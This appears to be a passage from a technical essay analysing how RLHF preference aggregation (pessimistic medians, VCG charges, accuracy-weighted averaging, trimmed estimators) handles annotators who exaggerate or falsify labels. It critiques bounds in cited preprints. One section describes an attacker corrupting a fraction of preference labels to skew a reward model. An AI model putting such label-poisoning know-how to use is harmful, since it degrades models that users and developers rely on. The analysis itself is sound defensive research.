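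More data does not remove this gain. If all three annotators' sets had a radius of 0.01 and annotator 2's were centred on (0.3, 0.008), the same lie would still gain 1. The theorem requires the bound to hold for every set of labels from the others, so the bound cannot be correct as stated. But annotator 1 gains the full amount only if annotator 2's estimate for the second feature lies between about 0.71 and 1 times the radius. This becomes less likely as the radius shrinks, so the gain averaged over plausible labels can still be small.

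The developer can restore a guarantee by replacing each annotator's ellipsoid with a separate interval for every feature, wide enough to contain the ellipsoid. The median set is then a box, and the algorithm chooses each feature's value separately. If an annotator's true weight is more than twice the interval's half-width, the honest interval lies entirely on the correct side of zero, and exaggerating gains the annotator nothing. If the weight is smaller, exaggerating can move the feature by at most 1, from 0 to the end of its range that the annotator prefers, so the annotator gains at most the weight itself. The total gain is therefore at most twice the sum of the half-widths. This bound still falls as 1/√n and is at most √d times the bound that the preprint's argument would give.

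### Why every policy needs coverage

The single-annotator bound on a pessimistic policy's loss involves only the coverage of the best policy. The bound on manipulation involves the coverage of every policy, because the benchmark depends on the other annotators' labels. Strategyproofness must hold whatever those labels are, so the benchmark could be at any corner of the box.

In the earlier example of accurate, brief and stock responses, 99 of the annotator's 100 comparisons tested accuracy and one tested brevity, so the coverage coefficient was about 1 for the accurate response and 10 for the brief one. If we add a fourth response that is both accurate and brief, the policies form a box and κᵢ is about 10.05. The accurate response may well be best for the group, but the other annotators' reports could be such that whether the chosen response is brief depends on this annotator. Dividing the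 100 comparisons equally between accuracy and brevity would reduce κᵢ to 2. The developer would need about 25 times as many comparisons to reduce the bound by the same amount without changing the proportions.

κᵢ depends only on which pairs the annotators compare, so they cannot change it through their labels. The developer can therefore compute it before collecting any labels and add pairs where coverage is poor. This would not be true if annotators chose their own pairs.

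Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, approximate incentive compatibility, which requires only that an annotator can't gain much when everyone else is honest. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium. Because the other annotators' labels come from their true preferences, the bound doesn't have to allow for every policy they might induce. According to the preprint, it is enough to cover the policy that the algorithm outputs when everyone is honest.

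That condition is slightly too weak if it refers to the deployed policy. In the one-feature case with a weight of 0.05, honest reporting leads to a feature level of 0 about 94% of the time. That policy has a coverage coefficient of zero, which would imply that the annotator gains nothing by exaggerating, yet exaggeration gains 0.049 on average. The proof requires coverage of the benchmark, which is the policy the algorithm would choose if given this annotator's exact weights. This is still a much weaker requirement than covering every policy. If the benchmark gives the accurate response in the example above, the relevant coefficient is 1 instead of 10.

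The equilibrium guarantee suits annotators who expect the others to be honest. It offers less protection if some of the others are already exaggerating, because the benchmark may then be a policy the developer did not plan to cover.

### What each number does

The table shows how the theorem's bound changes from a starting point of 12 features, 101 annotators and a failure probability of 5%.

| Change | Effect on the bound | Comparisons per annotator needed to keep the old bound |
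|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per annotator n rise fourfold | half as large | – |
| Features d rise from 12 to 24, same κᵢ | 1.27 times as large | 1.6 times as many |
| Features d rise from 12 to 24, κᵢ grows as √d | 1.80 times as large | 3.2 times as many |
| Annotators k rise from 101 to 1,010 | 1.06 times as large | 1.1 times as many |

Additional features usually raise κᵢ too. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the comparisons cover them all equally well, κᵢ grows as √d, because a policy with every feature at −1 or 1 combines the uncertainty from all of them. The bound then grows nearly in proportion to d, so when d doubles, the developer needs between three and four times as many comparisons per annotator to keep the bound the same.

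The number of annotators enters only through the logarithm, which comes from requiring all k confidence sets to hold at once. But if the total number of comparisons is fixed, adding annotators leaves fewer comparisons for each. With 10,000 comparisons in total, the largest one-feature gain under the simpler rule is about 0.02 with 10 annotators and about 0.2 with 1,000.

Under pooled training, the gain from exaggerating depends on k and n in the opposite way. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which assumes unlimited labels, this gain falls as 1/k but does not shrink when everyone labels more. With 100 annotators, the limit for pooled training is about 0.003, and a pivotal annotator who gives 100 comparisons can gain over 20 times that against the median.

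The preprint extends the theorem to tasks with several steps, where annotators compare whole sequences of actions. The bound has the same form, with features averaged over the situations a policy encounters, but the hidden factor 1/γ is larger because two sequences can differ in reward by more than two single responses can. If LB is 1, going from one step to three multiplies this factor by 4.4.

### How often an annotator is pivotal

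The bound has to cover an annotator who knows that the others are evenly split, but most annotators aren't in that position. Suppose there are 101 annotators and one feature. If each of the other 100 is equally likely to favour either direction, they split evenly about 8% of the time. That falls to about 1% if 60% of the population favours one direction, and to about 1 in 77,000 if 70% does.

The average gain is therefore much smaller than the maximum. With 100 comparisons each and an evenly divided population, it is at most 0.08 × 0.068, or about 0.005, under the simpler rule. The division of the budget hardly matters to this figure. The chance of being pivotal falls as 1/√k, while the gain for a pivotal annotator rises as √k when the total N is fixed. Multiplied together, they give roughly

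0.54 / √N.

The worst-case bound greatly overstates a typical annotator's incentive to misreport, especially on features where most people agree. It is more realistic for an annotator who can see the others' labels or knows that the group is closely divided.

A small average gain does not make honesty optimal, though. With one feature, exaggerating in the preferred direction never makes an annotator worse off, so even someone who is almost certainly not pivotal has no reason not to exaggerate, apart from the effort and any wish to be honest. The lie has a limited effect because it keeps the true sign of the weight and prevents noise from hiding it, which brings the outcome closer to what the median would give if the developer knew everyone's weights.

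### Annotators who answer without noise

Suppose an annotator always picks the response they prefer. With one feature, a single label reveals the sign of their weight, and they gain nothing by exaggerating its size. With several features, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. But an annotator can still exaggerate one small weight relative to the others, so that it affects more of their choices.

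The remaining incentive depends on how accurately the labels reveal the direction of the parameter vector, since the direction determines the signs. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, studied how many labels it takes to estimate this direction when the feature differences are independent standard normal variables and the parameter vector has length 1. They found three regimes, depending on β. The table lists the regimes without constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column applies them to 12 features and 10,000 comparisons.

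| Inverse temperature | Comparisons needed for an error of ε | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| β up to about 1 | d / (β²ε²) | 0.035 at β = 1 |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | d / (βε²) | 0.011 at β = 10 |
| β above about 1/ε | d / ε | 0.0012 |

An estimated sign can be wrong only if the true weight is smaller than the estimation error, so the possible gain on each feature should shrink at about the same rate as the error. For nearly noise-free annotators, halving the possible gain takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

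The pessimistic median does not automatically benefit from this. The radius of its confidence sets includes the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the largest possible reward difference and is about 22,000 at a difference of 10. The confidence sets would therefore widen as annotators became more consistent, even though their labels revealed the signs more accurately. To benefit, the developer would need confidence sets designed for nearly noise-free answers.

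The faster rate also depends on which pairs the annotator compares. Random normal differences include many pairs between which an annotator is almost indifferent, and the choices on these pairs reveal small weights. A fixed list may contain no such pairs. Suppose an annotator has a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.05 on brevity, and the responses in every pair differ by 0.5 in both features. A noise-free annotator always picks the more accurate response, so no number of labels can reveal whether the brevity weight is 0.05 or −0.05. By reporting a brevity weight of 2, the annotator would change some of their choices and show that they prefer brevity. To remove this incentive to exaggerate, the developer would have to include pairs that differ in brevity but hardly at all in accuracy.

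## How fast the pessimistic median approaches the best policy

A developer who uses a median to guard against exaggeration gives up some welfare even when every annotator is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this loss for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward under the median of the annotators' uncertain weights. In their March 2025 preprint, they state that with honest labels the suboptimality is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

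c √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c k C √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here c stands for unspecified constants, and C is the largest coverage coefficient of the best policy across annotators. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is √(d/k) + kC√(d/n). Adding annotators shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, while adding comparisons per annotator shrinks only the second. This bound requires the comparisons to cover only the best policy, whereas the bound on manipulation required them to cover every policy. The short proof has a gap in its derivation of each term.

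### Where the two terms come from

Let z* be the average features of the best policy and ẑ those of the policy the algorithm chooses. Let θ̄ be the mean of the annotators' true parameters and μ their coordinate-wise median. The suboptimality is θ̄ · (z* − ẑ), but the algorithm works with medians, so the proof replaces θ̄ with μ. This replacement costs

(θ̄ − μ) · (z* − ẑ),

which is at most the distance between the mean and the median times the length of z* − ẑ.

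The rest of the loss is μ · (z* − ẑ). If every confidence set contains the annotator's true parameter, the median set contains μ. By the usual argument for pessimism, the remaining loss is then at most the difference between the best policy's reward under μ and its lowest reward over the median set. (The preprint takes a longer route through the set of possible averages, which adds two terms that cancel.)

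The preprint assumes that the annotators' parameters come independently from one distribution, in which extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with a spread of about σ. A lemma then shows that the distance between the mean and the median is at most of order σ√(d log(1/δ)/k). The √d comes from summing the squared gaps over d features.

The second term comes from replacing the annotators' true parameters with other vectors from their confidence sets, one annotator at a time. Each replacement changes the median by no more than it changes that annotator's weights. The preprint bounds the effect of each replacement on the best policy's reward by the radius of the confidence set times the coverage coefficient. Adding the bounds for all k replacements gives the factor k.

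With a single annotator, the mean and the median are the same vector, so the first term disappears. There is also only one replacement, so the bound reduces to the single-annotator result of Zhu and colleagues. The first term also disappears with k identical annotators, but the factor k stays. The bound for 100 identical annotators is therefore about 100 times the bound for one, even though the developer has 100 times as many labels about the same preferences. The preprint states the same bound for tasks with several steps.

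Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark that every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least order √(d/n), citing the construction that Zhu and colleagues used for one annotator. Copying that construction for several annotators gives a weaker lower bound. If k honest annotators all had the same parameter, a developer could pool their N labels, so the construction would show only that the worst-case suboptimality is at least order √(d/N). For identical annotators, the median's upper bound is k^1.5 times this lower bound, or 1,000 times for 100 annotators.

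### How many annotators the bound allows

The second term shrinks to zero only if k/√n does, so k must grow more slowly than √n. With 100 annotators, reducing k/√n to 0.1 takes a million comparisons from each.

Existing datasets are far from this. The ratio k/√n is about 3 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 350 for PRISM and 450 for Community Alignment. The bound multiplies this ratio by √d and by 1/γ, which is at least 4. With a coverage coefficient of 1 and ordinary constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for all three datasets.

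If the total N is fixed, then n = N/k. With C = 1, the bound becomes

√d × (k^(−1/2) + k^(3/2) / √N).

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² = √N/3, so the best number of annotators is

k = N^(1/4) / √3.

At this k, the second term is a third of the first, and the bound is about 1.75√d × N^(−1/8). Halving the bound takes 256 times as many comparisons. With a million comparisons, the best k is about 18, so each annotator gives about 55,000. Even at 10 seconds per comparison, that is more than 150 hours of work per person. A coverage coefficient of 10 reduces the best k to about 6.

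This calculation makes sense only if the annotators represent a larger population. Suboptimality is defined by the average welfare of the k annotators themselves, and a single annotator has no gap between mean and median, so the first term is much too large at k = 1. For a larger population, the error from sampling people adds another term of order 1/√k. Even with this term, the best k grows as N^(1/4), far more slowly than the N^(2/3) in the earlier model, which averages separate estimates.

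### Removing the factor k

The factor k arises because the proof adds up the changes in the annotators' weights, as if each annotator moved the median in turn and always in the same direction. In fact, the median weight on a feature moves by no more than the largest change in any one annotator's weight on it. For example, if every number in a list changes by at most 0.1, the median also changes by at most 0.1, however long the list is.

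To use this fact, the developer needs to know how uncertain each weight is separately. For annotator i and feature j, the half-width of the uncertainty is

hᵢⱼ = radius × √((Σᵢ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ),

where Σᵢ describes the pairs that annotator i compared. If hⱼ is the largest of these half-widths across annotators, the loss from estimation is at most

2 × (h₁|z*₁| + … + h_d|z*_d|).

This bound depends on k only through the logarithm in the radius. If all annotators see the same mix of comparisons and each comparison changes only one feature, the bound is at most √d times the single-annotator bound. With 12 features, √d is about 3.5, so the new bound is better for any pool of four or more annotators.

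The table shows both versions for a million comparisons, 12 features and a coverage coefficient of 1. It omits constants and logarithms, and all terms are multiples of √d.

| Annotators (k) | Comparisons each (n) | First term | Second term with factor k | Second term with factor √12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 0.447 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 55,556 | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
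| 289 | 3,460 | 0.059 | 4.9 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 31.6 | 0.110 |

With the factor √d, the best k is √(N/d), which is 289 here. The bound then falls as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 256 times as many.

Estimation error still limits the algorithm when k grows and n doesn't. Suppose every annotator has the same weight of 0.3 on one feature and compares 100 pairs that differ by 1 in it. Each annotator's estimate has a 95% interval of about ±0.39, so the median set runs from about −0.09 to 0.69. Because this range includes zero, the algorithm leaves the feature at 0 instead of raising it to 1, and everyone loses 0.3. Pooling the labels of 101 annotators would reduce the standard error to only 0.02, leaving no real doubt about the weight's sign. But the algorithm builds a separate confidence set for each annotator, and these sets don't narrow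 as more annotators join.

### Features that always change together

The uncertainty of each weight also matters because, when one annotator's vector is replaced, the median may follow that annotator on one feature and somebody else on another. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the effect of the replacement by using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as though the median moved by the annotator's whole change.

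This is harmless if Σᵢ is diagonal, because dropping some components of a change can then only reduce its size as measured by Σᵢ. It becomes a problem if features tend to vary together, as length and the number of headings do. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between a long answer with many headings and a short one with few. We can then estimate the sum of an annotator's two weights accurately from the labels, but we learn little about how it divides between length and headings. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 barely changes the fit, while raising only one of them by 1 changes it a lot.

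Suppose there are three annotators and the two features can range independently from −1 to 1. The last column gives one vector from each confidence set, with the same sum as the true weights.

| Annotator | True weights | Sum | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (−0.25, 1.25) |
| 3 | (1.25, 1.25) | 2.5 | (2.75, −0.25) |
| Median | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (−0.25, −0.25) |

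The mean of the true weights is also (0.5, 0.5), so the first term contributes nothing here. The best policy sets both features to 1 and has an average reward of 1. The comparisons cover this policy very well, and the developer knows accurately what reward each annotator would get from it. But the median of the possible weights gives it a reward of −0.5. If the confidence sets are long enough, every other policy with a nonzero feature also has a negative worst case. The algorithm therefore sets both features to 0, and its average reward is 1 lower than the best policy's.

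More comparisons of the same kind reduce the second term of the preprint's bound towards zero, but the loss remains. It also remains in a large pool with a third of the annotators in each role, so a larger k doesn't help. The bound based on separate half-widths is still valid but large here, because no comparison isolates either feature. To make it small, the developer would have to include long answers with few headings and short answers with many.

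### When the median and the mean have different signs

The first term has a more serious problem, which remains even if the developer knows every weight exactly. If the weights are known and the features range independently from −1 to 1, the pessimistic median policy depends only on the signs of the median weights, while the best policy depends on the signs of the mean weights. The suboptimality is therefore twice the sum of the absolute mean weights over the features where the two signs differ.

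This loss is small in a favourable population. Suppose people's weights on a feature follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With many annotators, the sample mean and median have opposite signs about 21% of the time, but mostly when both are close to zero. The average loss per feature is about 0.16/√k with k annotators, or 0.016 with 100. The loss is even smaller if the population's mean weight is far from zero.

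If the population is skewed, the median policy can differ from the best policy even when the population is large. In an earlier example, three annotators each gave a different feature a weight of 1 and the other two −0.1, and the median left everyone with −0.8 instead of 0.8. Suppose each of them now represents a third of a large population, where one group wants citations, another wants worked examples and the third wants definitions. The mean weight on every feature is about 0.27, so the best policy provides all three, but the median policy still avoids them.

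No available policy has lower average welfare, although each person would be even worse off with a policy that withheld their favourite feature and provided the other two. Recruiting more people makes the average result worse:

| Annotators drawn at random | Chance that one group has a majority | Average suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 11 | 37% | 1.21 |
| 101 | 0.08% | 1.60 |

In a small pool, one group often has a majority by chance and gets its favourite feature. A large pool reflects the population more closely, and the median then goes against all three groups. The preprint's bound falls to zero as k grows, provided n grows fast enough, so it cannot be correct for this population.

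The error is in the lemma about the distance between the mean and the median. The median can exceed the mean by some amount t only if at least half the annotators do. If each annotator does so with a probability below one half, the chance that half of them do falls exponentially with k. The preprint limits each annotator's probability with a tail bound, which guarantees a value below one half only when t is large compared with σ. The lemma applies the result to every t, including the small values that give the rate 1/√k. In the three-group population, two-thirds of people are more than 0.36 below the mean on each feature, and more sampling doesn't change that.

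Assuming symmetric weights would not be enough to make the lemma true. Suppose half the population gives a feature a weight of 1 and the other half gives it −0.5. The weights are symmetric around their mean of 0.25, but with an odd number of annotators the median is either 1 or −0.5, whichever is more common in the sample. The policy is wrong about half the time and loses about 0.5 when it is, so the average loss stays near 0.25 however many annotators are sampled. To get the rate 1/√k, the population's median must equal its mean on every feature, and enough people must have weights near that value.

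Without such an assumption, the annotators' median weight is still within one standard deviation of their mean, so the loss on a feature is at most two standard deviations. This bound is constant, so it doesn't imply convergence.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy "under appropriate policy coverage assumptions" as the numbers of annotators and samples increase. Coverage assumptions can't rule out the three-group example, because the developer in that example already knows all the weights. Convergence therefore needs an assumption about how preferences vary between people.

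The preprint also states a guarantee for the approximation ratio, which is the welfare achieved divided by the best possible welfare. If the best welfare is a positive constant and n is large enough, the ratio is supposed to be at least 1 minus a term of order √(d log(k/δ)/k). The proof has n where the statement has k, but k must be right, because more labels from the same people don't bring their median closer to their mean. The guarantee relies on the same lemma. If the three features range from 0 to 1 instead, the median provides none of them and achieves a welfare of 0, while the best policy achieves 0.8, so the ratio is 0. Letting a random annotator decide would achieve 0.27, a third of the best.

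The same kind of skew produces the worst case for random dictatorship, but Wojtowicz and colleagues report that it did not generally arise in their four datasets. This result is encouraging, though they tested random dictatorship on whole questions, and features that only some people need may be more skewed.

A developer can check for the problem by comparing the signs of the estimated means and medians. But switching to the mean wherever the signs differ would be unsafe, because annotators could then change the outcome by exaggerating.

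The median can miss other targets too. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that takes the median of its workers' reported probabilities and wants to match its most accurate worker. Even if all workers are truthful, the platform's average loss per round does not fall to zero, because the median doesn't give full weight to the most accurate worker.

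### What happens when annotators exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bound to annotators who follow a weakly dominant strategy, meaning a way of reporting that is never worse than any other, whatever the other annotators do. They argue that such a strategy keeps the true sign of every weight, because reversing a sign can only move the median the wrong way. The strategy may exaggerate the sizes of the weights, but they say this cannot increase the suboptimality, since it only makes estimation errors less likely to flip a sign.

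Exaggerating weights to protect their signs helps only if the median of the true weights has the right sign. Suppose the annotators in the three-group population each give 100 comparisons on every feature, with pairs that differ by 1 in that feature alone. If they are honest, their intervals are much wider than 0.1, so the median range for each feature includes zero. The algorithm leaves all three features at 0, and everyone gets a reward of 0. If they all multiply their weights by ten, the medians become clearly negative and the algorithm sets all three features to −1. Everyone then gets −0.8, because each annotator gains a little on the two features they mildly dislike but loses more on the one they want most. The suboptimality doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

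A weakly dominant strategy may not exist. If the weights an annotator can imitate have no limit, a larger exaggeration is always slightly more reliable than a smaller one, so no report is best. If the length of the whole weight vector is limited, annotators must choose which weights to exaggerate, and the best choice depends on which features divide the others. With one feature and a cap on its weight, reporting the cap in the preferred direction is dominant.

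### Comparison with averaging

If annotators are honest, averaging avoids both problems. The developer keeps the separate confidence sets but considers every possible average of the weights instead of every possible median. By the same argument for pessimism, the suboptimality is then at most

2 × radius × C.

This bound has no first term because average welfare depends on the mean itself. It has no factor k because each annotator's error has weight 1/k in the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is also valid, since an average uses each annotator's whole error vector rather than some of its components. In the example where two features change together, the developer knows the reward everyone gets from the best policy and chooses it. In the three-group example, the average weights are positive and the policy provides all three features. With 289 annotators and a million comparisons, the estimation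 term is 0.017 in the units of the earlier table, compared with 0.059 for the improved median bound.

Zhong and colleagues, who use this kind of pessimistic average, assume that annotators don't report strategically. How much that assumption matters depends on how many people exaggerate and by how much. If there are 101 annotators from the three-group population and the developer caps each weight at 2 in either direction, no single annotator can reverse the average on any feature. Reversing it would take about 15 people reporting −2 instead of −0.1.

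If everyone reports the cap in their preferred direction, averaging amounts to counting votes, and the average has the same sign as the median. Both methods then give the developer the same policy, so in this population averaging does no worse than the median when everyone is honest or when everyone exaggerates fully. Averaging can do worse when only some people exaggerate, because a small group can then override an honest majority under the average but not under the median.

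## Payments, learned weights and robust estimators

A developer who wants to keep the average can instead deal with false labels by charging annotators for the effect of their reports, giving less weight to annotators who turn out to be wrong, or discarding the labels that fit worst.

### Charging annotators for the harm to others

Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) charge, an annotator pays for the harm their report causes the other annotators. The developer finds the policy that would be best for the other annotators alone. The charge is the others' total reward under that policy minus their total reward under the chosen policy.

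In an earlier example, two annotators had weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first could switch the developer's choice from response A to response B by reporting (1, −1). Without the first annotator, the developer would choose A, which gives the second annotator a reward of 0.5.

| First annotator's report | Choice | First annotator's reward | Second annotator's reward | Charge to the first | First annotator's reward after the charge |
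|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the charge, the lie costs the annotator 0.25 instead of gaining them 0.25.

After the charge, an annotator is left with their own reward plus the others' reported rewards under the chosen policy, minus an amount that their own report can't affect. If they are honest, the developer chooses the policy that makes this sum as large as possible, so no other report can do better. The impossibility result for strategyproof methods doesn't apply because it covers only methods without payments. In the election with five annotators, the developer can safely choose the shared favourite, B, because the one annotator who prefers A would gain 0.01 by forcing a switch to A but would pay 4.

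*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups, such as the departments of a company, that share one model and its cost. Each group reports its size and a reward for every response. The provider maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, a group that values some responses more than others and gives none a reward of zero can gain by reporting a lower reward for its least favourite response, because the model then produces that response less often. With a VCG charge that also counts the penalty, reporting honestly is best for every group, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

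For common penalties such as KL divergence, Sun and colleagues prove that any other charge with this property differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer could therefore pay annotators a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study annotators who divide 100% between the possible answers instead of picking one. Each annotator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own. One way to combine the opinions is to take the lowest percentage anyone gives each answer and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator gives the first of two answers 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The combined figure for that answer is 33%, but the annotator can raise it to 60% by reporting about 87%. Park and colleagues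 instead choose the result with the smallest total distance from the reports, and charge each annotator for the extra distance they cause the others.

Such a charge can even protect the mean from misreporting. In the earlier example of answer lengths, the annotator who wanted 7 sentences could move the mean from 5 to 7 by reporting 17. Without this annotator, the mean would be 4.5. Suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the mean and their ideal. If the annotator reports honestly, they have a loss of 4 and a charge of 1. Reporting 17 eliminates the loss but raises the charge to 25.

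### What the developer must know to set charges

The developer has to know how much money a unit of reward is worth to each annotator, and can't learn this from comparisons. If the first annotator in the table values rewards three times as highly as the developer assumes, switching to B is worth 0.75 to them and costs only 0.5, so they again gain by lying. Sun and colleagues rescale each group's rewards so that its favourite response is worth 1 to each member, or so that all its rewards add up to 1. Either choice assumes an exchange rate between reward and money, which may be badly wrong for paid annotators, who may never use the model.

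The estimated rewards also have to be accurate. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain at most twice its size multiplied by the largest error in its estimated reward for any response. For a single annotator, that error falls as 1/√n if the comparisons cover every response, so the possible gain shrinks at the same rate as under the pessimistic median. Unlike the median, the charge lets the developer aim for the best average welfare.

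Calculating exact charges takes one extra training run per group, since the developer needs the best model without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can search only the checkpoints saved during the main run, but a group's report affects those checkpoints, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Alternatively, the developer can train without each group and stop early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, but some charges may become negative, meaning the developer pays the group.

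VCG charges also don't prevent collusion. Suppose seven annotators prefer B by 0.2 and three prefer A by 0.8. Honest reports add up to 1.4 for B and 2.4 for A, so the developer chooses A. If three of the seven claim to prefer B by 1, B's total rises to 3.8 and B wins. If any one of those three were absent, B would still win by 2.8 to 2.4, so none of them pays anything.

Sun and colleagues tested their charge on Llama-2 models with two simulated groups, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. With charges, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case. The theory nearly guarantees this result, because the provider picked the best model from a fixed set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can gain by lying than that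 charges would work on people. Park and colleagues did not test their charge.

### Weights that depend on accuracy

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proposes a method without payments for questions that the developer can later check. Workers report the probability that something is true, such as that a road is congested, and road sensors later show whether it was. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports, with every weight starting at 1. After each round, it multiplies a worker's weight by

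1 − α × (average squared error of the worker's reports),

where α is a small step size.

A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6, 0.28 if they report 0.8 and 0.40 if they report 1. Reporting honestly gives the smallest expected error, and because the new weight decreases linearly with the error, it also gives the highest expected weight. The standard Hedge method instead multiplies the weight by exp(−α × error), which is not linear in the error. With α = 1, the same worker would get the highest expected weight by reporting about 0.68.

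The guarantee concerns regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single worker. With k workers and T rounds, the regret is at most

3√(T ln k / 2)

if α is (2/3)√(2 ln k / T) and T is large enough to make α less than 1/2. The average regret per round therefore falls as 1/√T. With 50 workers, it takes about 280 rounds for the bound on this average to fall below 0.25, which is the squared error of someone who always reports 0.5. A variant that asks only one worker per round also has a regret of order √T. If the platform's check is wrong up to 5% of the time, a worker's best report is at most 0.05 from the truth, and the bound on average regret rises by at most 0.1.

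In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. This was an easy case, because the other four did no better than someone who always reports 0.5. A second experiment trained GPT-2 to tell whether a radio channel was busy, using reports combined in different ways over 20 rounds. The new weights scored higher than every other method, including the median, but the score counted the test questions that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, without subtracting those on which training made the model worse.

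Most preference labels can't be checked in this way. Sensors can show whether a road was congested, but nothing comparable shows which of two poems an annotator should prefer. A platform could treat the majority's answer as the truth, but the paper proves that workers can then increase their weight by agreeing with the majority. People with unusual tastes would lose influence by answering honestly.

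The model also assumes that workers want weight itself or the pay that comes with it. Someone who instead wants a navigation app to send traffic away from their street might falsely report congestion and accept a lower weight afterwards.

### Discarding the labels that fit worst

Robust estimation makes no assumption about why labels are false. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect all N comparisons and change the labels, the features of the responses or both in up to a fraction ε of them.

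The method replaces maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which looks for the reward parameter and the set of (1 − ε)N comparisons that fit each other best. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that are most probable under the current estimate and fitting a new estimate to them, until the fit barely improves. Because the attacker may also have changed the features, the developer first filters out comparisons with suspicious feature differences. Finally, the developer chooses a policy with a method that also tolerates corrupted data.

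The resulting bounds on suboptimality depend on coverage. The table gives them for single responses, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and coverage coefficients. The last two conditions are weaker than requiring coverage of every direction.

| Coverage condition | Bound | Effect of cutting ε from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction covered | √d × ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 5.3 times smaller |
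| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | d^1.5 × ε^(1/2) | 3.2 times smaller |
| Low relative condition number, small ε | d^0.75 × ε^(1/4) | 1.8 times smaller |

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in any of these bounds. Suppose an annotator's honest labels would favour A 55% of the time, and an attacker changes 10% of them so that A's share falls to 45%. A developer who sees 45% can't tell where the honest share was between 35% and 55%. With 10,000 comparisons, the error due to chance is about 0.5 percentage points, but the possible error due to the attacker is still 10 points. If the attacker can change only 1% of the labels, the two errors are about equal at 2,500 comparisons, and more data beyond that helps little.

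Poor coverage makes attacks easier. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 comparisons tested accuracy and one tested brevity, so an attacker who could change 1% of the labels would control everything the developer learned about brevity. Collecting 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the attacker could then change all 100 that tested brevity.

Trimming also biases the estimate when nobody has tampered with the labels. Suppose an honest annotator picks A over B 90% of the time and the developer discards the 5% of labels that fit worst. The discarded labels are all picks of B, so A's share rises to 94.7%, and the estimated reward difference rises from 2.2 to 2.9.

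Trimming does more damage when annotators disagree. If nine people in ten always pick A and the tenth always picks B, trimming 10% of the pooled labels removes the tenth person's view entirely. Fitting a separate model to each annotator's labels would avoid this, but trimming could not then correct someone whose labels are all false.

### Attackers and self-interested annotators

An attacker may want to make the policy worse even at their own expense, whereas a self-interested annotator lies only when it gets them something they want. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1. If they all double their weights, A's share of the labels rises from 73% to 88%, which changes about 15% of the labels but leaves A ahead. An attacker who changed the same number of labels could reduce A's share to 58%, and one who changed 25% could put B ahead.

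| Method | False reports it is designed for | What the developer needs | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG charges | One annotator seeking a better policy for themselves | Rewards measured in money | Possible gain falls as 1/√n |
| Learned weights | Workers seeking influence or pay | A truth to check reports against | Average regret falls as 1/√T |
| Trimming | Any changes to a fraction ε of the labels | An upper limit on ε | Reduces chance error, but not the error due to ε |

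Trimming limits the damage from a small number of false labels but doesn't make honesty the best choice for anyone. If 100 annotators give equal numbers of labels, each controls only 1% of them, but if they all have a reason to exaggerate, the share of false labels could easily exceed ε. Charges can keep everyone honest at once, but they don't stop an attacker who is willing to pay.

### How common are bad labels?

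Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in both datasets they examined. When PRISM annotators rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, their scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In the dataset of harm ratings, the figure was 36%, but some of those prompts did differ in harmfulness. Among prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

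Simple screening would not have removed the inconsistency. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, and people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

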